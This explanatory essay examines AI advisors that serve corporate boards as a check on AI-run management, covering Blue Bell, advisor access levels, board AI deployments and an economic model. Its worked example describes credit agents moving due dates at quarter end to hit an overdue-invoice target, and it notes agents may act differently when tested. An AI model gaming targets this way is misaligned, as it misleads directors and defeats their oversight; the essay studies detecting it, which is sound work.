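# AI advisors for corporate boards as a check on AI-run management

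## Why boards depend on management for information, and what changes when AI agents manage

A board-side advisor is an AI system that works for a company's directors rather than its managers. It reads the company's records and the papers that managers prepare, and it answers directors' questions, but it has no vote. The main reason to have one is information asymmetry, the gap between what management knows about a company and what its board knows. Corporations have always had this gap, but it may widen under agent management, where AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions with few or no human executives in between. Directors would be supervising systems that work faster than any person can read and that draft the reports on their own performance.

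### What a board does and how it learns about the company

Large companies have many shareholders, and most of them own too little to justify the effort of watching the managers. According to Armour and Eidenmüller's *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the standard explanation for much of corporate law is that scattered owners cannot easily coordinate, so managers may be tempted to serve themselves. Shareholders therefore elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, advises on large decisions such as acquisitions, monitors the company's performance, and replaces the chief executive if performance is poor. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, places a company's business under the management or direction of its board. In practice, the boards of public companies delegate nearly all of the management and keep the oversight.

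At a typical American public company, almost all directors other than the chief executive are independent, meaning that they do not work for the company and have no close ties to those who run it. This is also why they are part-time, since a director who worked at the company every day and lived on its salary would be one of the people the board is there to judge. Most directors have other work. Laurie Yoler, who co-wrote *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), was then a partner in a venture-capital firm, a director of the consumer-goods company Church & Dwight and a member of five advisory boards. Armour and Eidenmüller compare the position to walking a tightrope, because an independent director has to be detached enough to judge management and engaged enough to be useful.

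Such a director learns about the company mostly from management. Before each meeting, management prepares a board pack, the set of papers for the discussion. Executives then present at board and committee meetings, and write or call between meetings when something comes up. Directors can ask questions and request more information. For some matters they hire an outside adviser, such as a consultant or a banker, to supply market information or a second view, and the auditor tests the financial statements against the books. But management chooses the type, structure and framing of most of what directors see, as Larcker and colleagues point out, and the law lets directors rely on it unless there are warning signs. Larcker and colleagues also cite a study by the accounting firm Deloitte from some twenty years earlier, which found a mismatch between the information directors considered important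 to performance and the measures they received. Boards can get even less information on newer subjects. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a 2026 post by four board advisers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes boards whose entire knowledge of the company's use of AI is a "sanitized two-page update once a quarter".

### Blue Bell

In April 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, recalled all its products. Listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal, had spread through its plants, and three people had died. A shareholder sued the directors and two executives, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. The account below comes from Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It consists of the shareholder's allegations, drawn in part from the board's minutes, which the court had to read in the shareholder's favour because no trial had yet tested them.

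Federal and state inspectors had been finding faults at the plants since 2009, including a pipe that dripped condensation into cartons waiting to be filled. In 2013 the company had five positive tests for listeria. On 20 and 24 January 2014 it received more positive results for its Oklahoma plant from an outside laboratory. The board met on 29 January, and the minutes do not mention those results. Ten positive tests came in that year. During the same period, the directors heard that the Texas environmental regulator had given "a good report" (April) and that an outside sanitation audit "went well" (September). On 19 February 2015 company swabs at the Texas plant tested positive, and the board met that day without discussing listeria. It first discussed listeria six days later, after a limited recall had begun, and left the response to management.

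Both pieces of good news could have been true, and the audit may well have been successful. But management passed on the favourable items and kept back the laboratory results, so a director who read every page of every board pack would not have learned of them. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, had himself received federal inspectors' findings in 2009 and 2010, and he became chairman of the board in 2014.

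The lower court had dismissed the suit because it counted Blue Bell's sanitation manual, outside testing, and regular executive reports on operations as monitoring. Strine replied that these showed management following routine rules. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring management to bring safety reports to the directors. Executives discuss operations at any company's board meetings, so general discussion of the plants could not count as a system for learning whether the ice cream was safe.

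The directors of Blue Bell thus had nominal control, meaning formal authority to decide without the knowledge or time needed to decide differently. They could have closed a plant in January 2014, but they had no reason to consider it. An AI advisor might have given them a reason if it had access to the laboratory reports. With only the board pack, it would have produced a fluent summary of a successful audit. An advisor's value as a check therefore depends on access to source records, that is, the original ledgers, contracts, messages and system logs from which reports are compiled.

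A later episode at the same company suggests that information is not always enough for a board to control management. In February 2016, when everyone knew about the listeria, the board voted to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive. After Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, the board voted again and gave him both posts back.

### Three arrangements, and how far each exists

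An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that is given a goal and takes a series of actions towards it, such as running software or sending messages, without a person directing each step. Management's agents run a company's operations and draft its reports to the board. How much these agents change the board's position depends on how many human managers remain between them and the directors.

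In the mildest arrangement, a company's human executives use agents as tools. This is already common, though it is harder to tell how much companies rely on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and 57% reported using agents for work beyond chat and single-step automation. Anthropic sells this technology, and the people it surveyed were likely to be customers. Its data on what agents actually do show a narrower range of use. According to a summary on a forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, software engineering made up nearly half of agent activity on Anthropic's public interface, and most actions were low-risk and reversible. The Decoder put it more bluntly in the title of its article, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The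 survey and the usage data are compatible, since a company counts as a user in the survey however little its agents do. In this arrangement the board still deals with human executives, who can explain themselves and whom it can dismiss.

In the next arrangement, agents run a whole function, such as purchasing or product development, under a human chief executive. The best-documented case that comes close to this is at Anthropic, and the figures are the company's own. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share was below 1% in February according to Mint's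 *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and 1% in March according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, so the rise took about half a year. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

So the leading public example covers roughly a quarter of one function, under supervision, at a company that makes agents and has strong reasons to try them first. AP (2026) reported an independent analysis in November which found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But a faster pace does not establish who is making the decisions, and it would be unwise to generalize from Anthropic to ordinary companies.

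The last arrangement is a subsidiary that agents run almost entirely. Armour and Eidenmüller introduced the "self-driving subsidiary" as a thought experiment. Their deliberately narrow examples are a financial vehicle that holds a pool of loans and a company that owns a single driverless taxi and handles its orders and billing by algorithm. The law is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human. Delaware does, although on one reading a company's charter can dispense with the board altogether. As of 2026, the self-driving subsidiary remains a concept from the legal literature, and the closest examples are small trials such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a shop. If such subsidiaries arrive, the parent company's directors will still have to answer for the decision to set them up, and they will have no executive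 below them to question.

### What agent management changes for the board

The most obvious change is that AI agents make more decisions, and make them faster, which hurts the board. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and Mint reported that the company's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 370 every second. Most were presumably trivial by boardroom standards, such as commands to run a test or open a file. Even so, a board that meets every couple of months can correct a mistaken instruction only after agents have acted on it many times.

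The same activity leaves a record, which could help directors. Human managers settle a good deal in conversation, and afterwards nobody can show who knew what. Agents work through text and software, so a company that keeps its logs has a far fuller account of its own conduct than Blue Bell had. But that account is too long for any director to read. At Anthropic, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human. Directors can use such logs only if a machine reads them on their behalf, which is probably the best argument for a board-side advisor. However, whoever sets the machine's filter also decides what directors learn from the logs.

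Boards are clearly worse off when the systems they are judging draft the reports. The 26% figure shows how this can happen without any bad intent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Anthropic disclosed all this, and the figure may well be right. But a director who received it in a board pack would be reading one Claude model's assessment of work done by Claude, and would need another way to get the underlying records to find out whether a different assessor would have agreed.

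Outsiders have little evidence to check such figures against. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from within the companies. The evaluation organisation METR got inside access to Anthropic and published its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, explaining that it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. Even with access, METR could plausibly interpret much of the redacted evidence in several ways. A board has a much stronger claim on the company's records than the public has, but directors who receive only their advisor's conclusions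 are in much the same position as METR's readers.

Directors can also learn about a company by talking to its employees. After the outbreak, former Blue Bell workers told journalists that management had ignored complaints about conditions at the Texas plant, and one described spilled ice cream left to pool on the floor. A director who walked through the plant and talked to the staff might have heard this years earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Directors of such a company would have far fewer employees to talk to, and those who remained would be close to the chief executive. This loss is easy to overstate, since the informal channel evidently failed Blue Bell's board too.

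Agents might be easier to oversee than executives because they have no career or bonus to protect. Armour and Eidenmüller argued in 2020 that automated processes do not lack fidelity, so the costs of managers pursuing their own ends should fall, and people would exercise discretion mainly in choosing how to set up and test the systems. A board could then concentrate on those choices, which would be fewer but more important. They allowed that the total cost might only change form. They also warned of "dashboard myopia", which means focusing on what is easy to measure and missing long-term risks or harm to outsiders. A board that relies on its agents' figures would be prone to it. The premise of fidelity also looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Soni reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and undertook to publish such reports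 regularly. Directors can inspect the instructions an agent received, but they cannot assume that the agent followed them.

All of this affects whether the board keeps real control. People who work with coding agents already face a small version of the problem. In an Anthropic study carried by CFA UK, new users let the agent proceed without approving its individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply surrendered control. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for trouble instead. Boards have always had to work this way, because no board approves every action. But a programmer who interrupts an agent can see what it is doing at that moment, and directors cannot. Unless something tells directors when to step in, they will still have the power to interrupt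 but won't know when to use it.

Larcker and colleagues expect AI tools to supply this. They think directors who can search and synthesise company data themselves will be much less "in the dark" and will no longer have to wait for management to raise a matter. They also expect directors to spend substantially more time preparing, because there will be much more material to go through, and executives to rehearse their presentations against the same kind of tool. It is an open question how these effects balance out for a part-time director with another job, and whether the board's own advisor would give it knowledge it can act on or only more text.

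## What an AI advisor to the board does, step by step

A distributor of building supplies, for example, sells to several thousand contractors on credit. Its AI agents decide how much each contractor may owe and how long it has to pay, and they revise these terms as orders arrive. Companies will probably let agents manage credit terms early on, since the decisions are small, frequent and mostly about numbers. According to the latest board pack, overdue invoices fell over the past year from 5% to 4% of what customers owe. One director has heard that contractors are short of cash, so the board asks its AI advisor whether customers have become less likely to pay.

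### From a question to a briefing

The advisor first gathers data, working from the directors' question and a list of the systems it may read. Ledgers don't record "credit quality" directly, so the advisor has to turn the question into things it can count, such as the share of invoices past due, the number of days' sales that customers owe, and the debts the company has written off. It then copies the relevant files, which might include three years of board packs, the invoice ledger, the bank statements and the log of the agents' credit decisions. This step produces a dated set of files and a list of anything the advisor requested but did not get. Directors should see that list too, because a missing month may matter more than the months they have.

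Next, the advisor checks these files against one another. It adds up the invoices and compares the total with the figure in the board pack, matches payments in the ledger to money arriving at the bank, looks for gaps in the invoice numbers, and checks whether the definition of "overdue" has stayed the same throughout. It ends up with a set of figures that agree, plus any discrepancies it could not resolve. Bank statements are especially valuable because the bank produces them. If management's systems produced both files, agreement between them is much weaker evidence.

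The advisor compares the checked figures with earlier board packs and outside benchmarks, such as insolvency statistics or competitors' accounts, and produces a short list of differences that need explaining. Earlier packs show the trend and what management used to report. If a table of unpaid invoices by age appeared every quarter for three years and then disappeared, the advisor can flag the omission at once because it has read all the packs. A director who joined last spring would probably not know the table had existed.

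The advisor then asks management's agents to explain the unexplained differences and collects their answers, along with any supporting records. It can also rerun the agents' decisions. For example, it can give a test copy of the credit agent an old case with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. Using a copy ensures that no customer receives an offer. Boards have never been able to do this with a human credit manager, who would remember the case. The result is meaningful only if the copy has the same model version and instructions as the original, and the same inputs apart from the changed fact. The advisor also has to run each case several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. The agent may also behave differently when a case looks like a test.

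Finally, the advisor writes a briefing of a page or two that answers the question, cites the records behind the answer, gives management's explanation, and lists whatever remains unsettled. The hard part is choosing what to include, because several thousand customers will generate hundreds of small discrepancies, and a briefing that listed them all would be as unreadable as the logs. But if the advisor picks three, it has the same power over the directors' attention that management has through the board pack. The directors still have to decide whether to tighten credit, press the chief executive, or leave things alone.

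### Four levels of advisor

An advisor can carry out these steps only on material it can access. A level 1 advisor summarises the board pack. A level 2 advisor also uses public data, and a level 3 advisor also uses the company's source records. A level 4 advisor can also question management's agents or rerun their decisions with altered facts. The distributor's board would get a different answer at each level.

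At level 1, the advisor would report that overdue invoices fell from 5% to 4%. A good one would also notice from the financial pages that customers now owe 50 days' sales, up from 40 a year ago. They owed £40 million then, when sales were £1 million a day, and owe £52.5 million now, with sales at £1.05 million a day. The overdue share fell even though customers were taking about ten days longer to pay. A director could do this arithmetic, but the figures may be sixty pages apart. The advisor could not tell from the pack why customers were taking longer. They might be paying later because their finances are weak, or the company might have offered longer terms to win strong customers.

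With public data, a level 2 advisor could add that insolvencies among contractors have risen by a fifth and that two listed competitors have reported more late payment. The distributor's improvement now looks surprising. Perhaps its agents choose customers better than competitors do, or perhaps the 4% no longer measures what it used to. The pack alone would not have revealed this discrepancy unless management had chosen to include news about other companies. Still, the level 2 advisor can only tell the directors that the figure is odd.

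The advisor finds the explanation in the source records. According to the decision log, the agents extended the due dates on a batch of unpaid invoices from 30 days to 60 in the last weeks of the quarter. The invoices no longer counted as overdue, so £4.2 million that customers should already have paid dropped out of the figure. The advisor restores the original dates and gets the last row of this table.

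| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per day | £1.00m | £1.05m |
| Owed by customers | £40.0m | £52.5m |
| Days' sales owed | 40 | 50 |
| Overdue by current due dates | £2.0m (5%) | £2.1m (4%) |
| Overdue by original due dates | £2.0m (5%) | £6.3m (12%) |

The agents had not moved any due dates a year earlier, so the 5% and the 12% are comparable. Every number in the board pack was correct, but late payment has more than doubled.

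The agents may still have had a good reason, such as giving more time to sound customers who were about to place large orders, and the log may well record it. A level 4 advisor would ask the agent, but the answer is only more text from the system under examination. So the advisor instead reruns 60 of the extensions. It first gives each customer a much worse payment record, and the agent still grants 57 of the 60. It then restores the real record and moves the due date from just before the end of the quarter to just after it, and the agent grants only 14. The reporting date evidently matters far more to these decisions than the customer does. A likely cause is an instruction to keep overdue invoices below some target, which the agents met in the easiest way available.

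The source records could have shown that extensions bunched at the end of the quarter, but large orders might bunch there too. Changing one fact at a time in the rerun separates the effect of timing from the effect of order size. Directors who had only the level 3 finding would probably tell management to tighten credit, whereas the rerun suggests that they should change the target.

The directors in the example know less than management, partly because they did not absorb everything they received and partly because management never sent them some information. Levels 1 and 2 mostly help directors absorb what they received, although public data can suggest that something is missing. An advisor needs source records to find what management left out, such as the laboratory results at Blue Bell.

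### Lloyds, Samruk-Kazyna and IHC

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom. Its executives and directors reportedly use the system to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and reduce bias in decisions. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, described it more modestly to Retail Banker International, saying Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to prepare for discussions through faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives. The outlet added that at that stage the tool mainly helped executives prepare. Because the system serves executives as well as the directors who judge them, it is only partly an advisor to the board.

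Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI "Boardroom Bot" in FTSE First* reports that the bank gave the system access to confidential material in a controlled environment. This material could include source records, or it could be only board packs, which are also confidential. The supplier, Board Intelligence, describes a product with two tiers in *AI that adds intelligence to your board*. The first, which corresponds to level 1, summarises the pack, links it to past discussions, and points out missing perspectives and "gaps in candour". The second, which corresponds to level 2, adds outside intelligence on competitors, markets and regulation, with expertise in more than 130 subjects. The tool can detect gaps in candour only if they leave some trace in the text, so it would probably find none in the distributor's pack. Lloyds may have something more powerful, since Board Intelligence also builds custom systems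 for large financial institutions, but the public evidence supports level 2 at most.

Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, expects a later version could interrupt a meeting to disagree with the directors. This would change when directors hear from the advisor but would not give it more to read. She considers giving an AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) on 2 October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent digital member of its board, with voting rights. According to Ospanov, of the Kazakh law firm Unicase, the fund's sole shareholder made the appointment. SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a language model from Kazakhstan. It attended its first board meeting on 17 October 2025, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The prime minister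 chaired the meeting, which reviewed nine months of results. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items", but also reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal. Samruk-Kazyna has kept SKAI as a pilot, and the fund's *Board of Directors* page lists it with the human members.

SKAI's vote doesn't show what information it has. The fund says SKAI analyses internal and external regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It could therefore detect that a proposal breaks a rule or contradicts a board decision from 2012, which a busy director might well miss. But the board's past decisions don't record what its companies actually did, so this description puts SKAI at about level 2, though with records that go back unusually far. The fund is also building a central data platform with real-time access under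 the SKAI name, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. SKAI might be above level 2 if the voting system draws on that platform, but whether it does is unclear. If it does not, SKAI has much the same nominal control as Blue Bell's directors had.

Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) had put an AI system in its boardroom more than a year earlier. IHC (2024) announced in February that an AI called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer, a position the Abu Dhabi Media Office described as non-voting. IHC says Aiden analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends at its first meeting, on 6 May 2024. Its use of market trends puts it at level 2. The business data could put it at level 3 if IHC means ledgers and contracts, but the phrase could equally mean old annual accounts.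 The best proof of level 3 would be an example of something important that Aiden found and management had not reported.

IHC's descriptions also don't make clear whom the system works for. A later company release, carried by Zawya, says that Aiden has worked with both the board and the senior executives and has been "executing strategic tasks". If it carries out work for the executives, it is partly observing its own work. The first announcement also credited the system to the technology company G42, in collaboration with Microsoft, while the later release credits a developer called aleria.

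The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* mentions a smaller case, Alice Ing, a virtual adviser that the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed to its board in 2024 for its knowledge of property data. In another, the venture-capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a full vote on investments in 2014, although INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes the algorithm as "really just a faster data analyst".

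There is no public evidence that any of these systems operates at level 4. The obstacle is probably access more than technology, since Anthropic already uses automated systems to read its agents' transcripts in bulk. But the company's management runs that monitoring, and a board would need its own.

### How many boards use AI

Surveys disagree widely about how common AI is in boardrooms, mostly because they ask different people different questions. The highest figure concerns what boards should do. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 executives with the research group The Conference Board, found that 99% thought boards should be using AI for oversight. Boards oversee these executives, who evidently do not feel threatened by the idea. They may be picturing AI that helps directors read their board papers, and might be less keen on AI that can search the company's ledger.

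Directors report much less actual use. In a separate PwC survey, 35% said their boards had already integrated AI into oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Corporate Governance Trends to Watch*, which gives no sample size. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* reports even lower use in a May 2026 Nasdaq study, in which 10% of respondents were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no current plans. Only 8% said their board used an approved AI tool.

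OnBoard (2026), by contrast, reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. OnBoard sells board-management software, and the figure comes from its annual survey of 531 governance professionals, which closed on 1 June 2026. The 8% and the 92% could both be roughly right, because the first counts boards that have approved a tool and the second counts individuals who have used any AI at all, most of them on public consumer models. DIG@NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026) found the same pattern in Norway, where directors' own use had outpaced their competence and their institutions' readiness. A director who uploads a board pack to a public chatbot is using a level 1 advisor, or perhaps level 2 if the chatbot can search the web, and is also creating a confidentiality problem.

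Board Intelligence, which supplies Lloyds, has also published figures. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) reports on a survey of 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and chief financial officers at organisations with revenues above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. In it, 84% of directors said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led. Birchall cites a Board Intelligence survey in which 49% of directors said their boards were actively reviewing the matter. Board Intelligence sells board software and benefits if boards find the question pressing. Neither percentage measures use of AI, since a board can discuss the subject without having any. Jørgensen (2026), who also works for Board Intelligence, repeats the 49% in *How AI could raise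 the standard of corporate governance* and adds that nearly half of public companies have yet to formally enable AI in board activities.

The reported uses are mostly modest. A fund-services executive whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year told Birchall that AI mainly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. One director at a company that makes many acquisitions has an AI argue against every deal. This is sensible and needs no special access, but the AI still has to argue from the figures that management supplied. The head of Diligent, a board-software company, recalled describing its board bot to a chief executive, who replied "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI" and added that he wanted to make them nervous. An AI director that a chief executive buys to make board members nervous would hardly be working for the board.

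### Six human boards against one of chatbots

The most direct comparison of AI and human directors is *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton. It describes an experiment in which human and AI boards deliberated on the same business case. The AI board was a simulation in which several agents followed standard board procedure and interacted through a structured memory system without human help.

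Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, adds much of the detail. Six boards consisted of human executives and one of AI chatbots. All had the same agenda and held a two-hour meeting, which produced a transcript. The human boards assessed themselves afterwards, and independent human experts and AI assessors judged all seven. They used eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decision was to implement
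- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the performance of the chair

The AI board did better than the human boards in almost every respect. According to INSEAD's summary of the article, it "significantly outperformed" them on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusivity and planning for implementation. Neither that summary nor Stern gives scores, so it is hard to judge the size of the gap. The assessors wrote that the human boards kept discussing options without reaching a clear strategy, rarely set concrete targets, and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read". They wrote that the AI board cited figures from the documents, attached contingencies and next steps to its decisions, and "reconciled discrepancies in real time". It did worse on the informal and interpersonal side of governance, including building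 trust.

One AI board and one business case are a thin basis for general claims. A different case or another set of agents might have narrowed the gap. The format also favoured the AI board, because people who talk for two hours leave a messy transcript, while language models produce orderly text whether or not the thinking behind it is good. AI assessors might favour writing that resembles their own, although the human experts were also critical of the human boards. The experiment does support a level 1 advisor fairly well, because the human directors had not properly absorbed the papers and a system that had read them would have helped.

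The two lead researchers draw moderate conclusions. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD told Stern that AI could help a human board by summarising the papers, working out alternative scenarios, coaching the discussion (for instance, telling the chair that someone has not had a chance to speak), and joining the meeting as a quasi-member. He connects the summaries with information asymmetry, and they would help with papers that directors receive but do not read. None of these uses depends on access to source records. Valery Yakubovich of Wharton is more worried about errors, which he expects to escalate once an AI system has made one. For example, if the distributor's advisor misread the definition of "overdue" while checking the files, every later step would build on the mistake.

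A trial on a working board also suggests that AI can improve a discussion. The Institute of Directors NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes a family-owned company whose board was deciding how fast to carry out a programme across its plants. The AI reframed the question, and the board chose four years instead of three. According to Hutcheson, who recounts the trial, the AI did not pick the speed but "stopped a 20-year-old memory from picking it". It was less useful on the company's €600 million reserve. It had the figure but missed the reserve's purpose, treating it as money to optimise. The board kept the reserve because it let the family refuse a takeover or outside investors.

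Neither the experiment nor the trial shows that an AI advisor can detect a misleading report. The eight criteria reward a board for using the facts in its papers, but none covers whether those facts are complete. The nearest evidence is the comment that the AI board reconciled discrepancies, but those were in the material it already had, and a careful misleading report contains no discrepancies. If the distributor's pack had been the business case, a board that quoted the 4%, praised the agents and set a target of 3.5% for next year would have scored well on use of facts and on implementation, even though it would have given the agents another reason to move due dates.

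To measure detection, researchers would have to know what a board pack leaves out and keep that from the advisor. They could build a company with complete source records and write two board packs for it, one honest and one that omits something important. Advisors at each of the four levels would then receive one of the packs without being told which. The researchers would count how often each advisor found the omission and how often it raised an alarm about the honest pack. Counting false alarms is as important as counting detections, because an advisor that objected to every pack would look sceptical in a transcript, but its directors would soon stop listening.

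## How management responds when the board is better informed

Researchers can test an advisor on a fixed board pack, but real managers would know that the board had an advisor and might respond by telling the directors less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled a version of this problem, in which a board both advises a chief executive and monitors her. The more she tells the directors, the better their advice gets, but the same information makes it easier for them to judge her and interfere. If the board is tough enough, she does better to withhold the information and go without the advice. Shareholders may therefore prefer a board that is somewhat friendly to her, because she will tell it more.

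A board-side advisor could cause the same reaction. It might find moved due dates in a decision log, but the log won't show that a chief executive is privately unsure whether an acquisition makes sense. Directors usually learn that only if she tells them, and she may be more reluctant to tell a better-equipped board.

Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, add AI to the problem, along with pay and dismissal, which the 2007 model left out. Their conclusion is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI for directors will offset AI for managers.

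### Asking the board or asking the AI

The model covers two periods and includes shareholders, a board that acts as a single person, and a chief executive. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The board then hires a chief executive and offers her a bonus for success. If she makes the effort, she finds a deal, which can stand for any project or problem that calls for judgement. Deals vary in difficulty (x) and chief executives vary in knowledge (z). Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. Without AI, she assesses the deal correctly if z is at least as large as x, which happens half the time. A correct assessment earns the company 1 and a wrong one earns nothing.

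She then checks her own assessment. If it is right, she goes ahead alone. If it is wrong, she has to ask either the board or an AI for a second one. The directors know enough to solve any deal, but while they help her they neglect routine compliance work, and with probability η this loses the company the equivalent of one deal. Their help is therefore worth 1 − η in expectation. The AI succeeds with probability κ. Asking it is private and free, and the company cannot deny her access. The board is still the better adviser by assumption, so 1 − η is larger than κ.

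The board must decide whether to keep the chief executive before the result of the first deal arrives, so it sees only whether she asked for its help. If she did, the board knows that she failed to solve the deal alone. Her chance of solving the next one alone is then one in three, against one in two for a newcomer, so a tough board replaces her at the start of the second period. A weak board finds dismissal too painful and keeps her. Monitoring intensity (π) is the probability that the board turns out to be tough, and shareholders set it when they choose how independent the board is.

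In the April 2026 version of Ferreira and Li's paper, the chief executive learns at once whether she can solve a deal, with no checking stage. The August version changes the timing and the treatment of contracts, but the formulas below are the same in both.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost to the chief executive of the effort to find a deal | 0.02 |
| B | private value to her of holding the job for one period | 0.048 |
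| w | her bonus if the first deal succeeds | follows from the model |
| η | chance that helping her costs the company one unit of output | 0.4 |
| α | how far AI extends her own ability (1 = not at all) | 1 or 1.5 |
| κ | chance that her AI solves a deal she can't | 0 or 0.2 |
| β | how far AI improves the board's advice (1 = not at all) | 1 or 1.1 |
| π | monitoring intensity | follows from the model |

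The two parameters for the chief executive's AI describe different uses. The parameter α applies when she uses AI as a tool, which lets her solve any deal whose difficulty is at most αz. The parameter κ applies when the AI works alone, like a colleague, and a κ of 0.2 means it solves a fifth of the deals she can't. Because those deals tend to be hard, the same AI would solve about 45% of all deals.

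Leaving β at 1 for now, a chief executive who has failed will ask the board only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B.

The left side is what she expects if she asks the board, which is a good chance of the bonus and another period in the job if the board turns out to be weak. The right side is what she expects from the AI, which is a smaller chance of the bonus but a safe job, because the board never learns that she failed.

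In the example without AI, κ is zero, the bonus is 0.04 and π is 0.5. Asking the board is worth 0.048, half from the expected bonus and half from the expected value of keeping her job. Keeping quiet is also worth 0.048, so she is just willing to ask. If she has an AI with κ = 0.2 and nothing else changes, keeping quiet is worth 0.056 and she stops asking, even though the AI solves 20% of these deals and the board's help is worth three times as much as the AI's.

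If shareholders want her to keep talking to the board, they can make it softer. At the same bonus, π would have to fall from 0.50 to 0.33. But she must also find it worthwhile to look for deals at all, and this second condition pushes π down further. When α is 1 it reads

(2 − η)w − πB ≥ 2c.

Her bonuses have to cover the cost of the effort and also the risk that the effort will expose her, since a chief executive who never finds a deal never fails at one. A softer board reduces that risk, so the company can pay a smaller bonus. With a smaller bonus she cares less about the board's help, and the board has to become softer still. The process settles where both conditions hold exactly. Solving them for the general case, with AI on both sides, gives

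w = 2cα / (2α − 1 + κ)

π = (β(1 − η) − κ) · 2cα / (B(2α − 1 + κ)).

The table shows results calculated from these formulas. The values of η, B, c, κ and α are the ones Ferreira and Li use to draw their graphs, and the value of β is only an illustration.

| | Bonus | Monitoring intensity | Chance that the board replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.040 | 0.50 | 25% |
| She has AI (κ = 0.2) | 0.033 | 0.28 | 14% |
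| She has AI (κ = 0.2) and so does the board (β = 1.1) | 0.033 | 0.32 | 16% |
| Her AI also works as a tool (κ = 0.2, α = 1.5) | 0.027 | 0.23 | 8% |

In every row, a chief executive who fails still tells the board. The AI does harm just by being available, because shareholders have to make the board more lenient to stop her from using it. The model therefore predicts that directors will know about a problem but be less willing to act on it. Something like this happened at Blue Bell in 2016, when the directors knew all about the listeria and still reinstated Paul Kruse in both of his posts.

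An AI that weakens monitoring can still leave the company better off. An AI that replaces the board's advice (κ) lowers profit because weak chief executives stay longer, and the chief executive gains nothing either, since her lower pay exactly offsets her safer job. In the example, monitoring intensity falls by almost half, but expected profit over the two periods falls by only about 0.1%, from 1.565 to 1.563. An AI that improves the chief executive's own work (α) also weakens monitoring, but profit rises to 1.70. These parameters illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real company. Even so, shareholders who saw these numbers would probably accept the AI and the weaker monitoring.

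### How plausible the mechanism is

In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Ferreira gives the example of a chief executive considering an acquisition. She might once have consulted the directors early about strategic fit and risks. With an AI that produces summaries and scenarios in minutes, she may feel less need to, and the directors then see less of how she reaches her decision. He also cites recent survey evidence that AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025 and that chief executives used AI more often than other executives.

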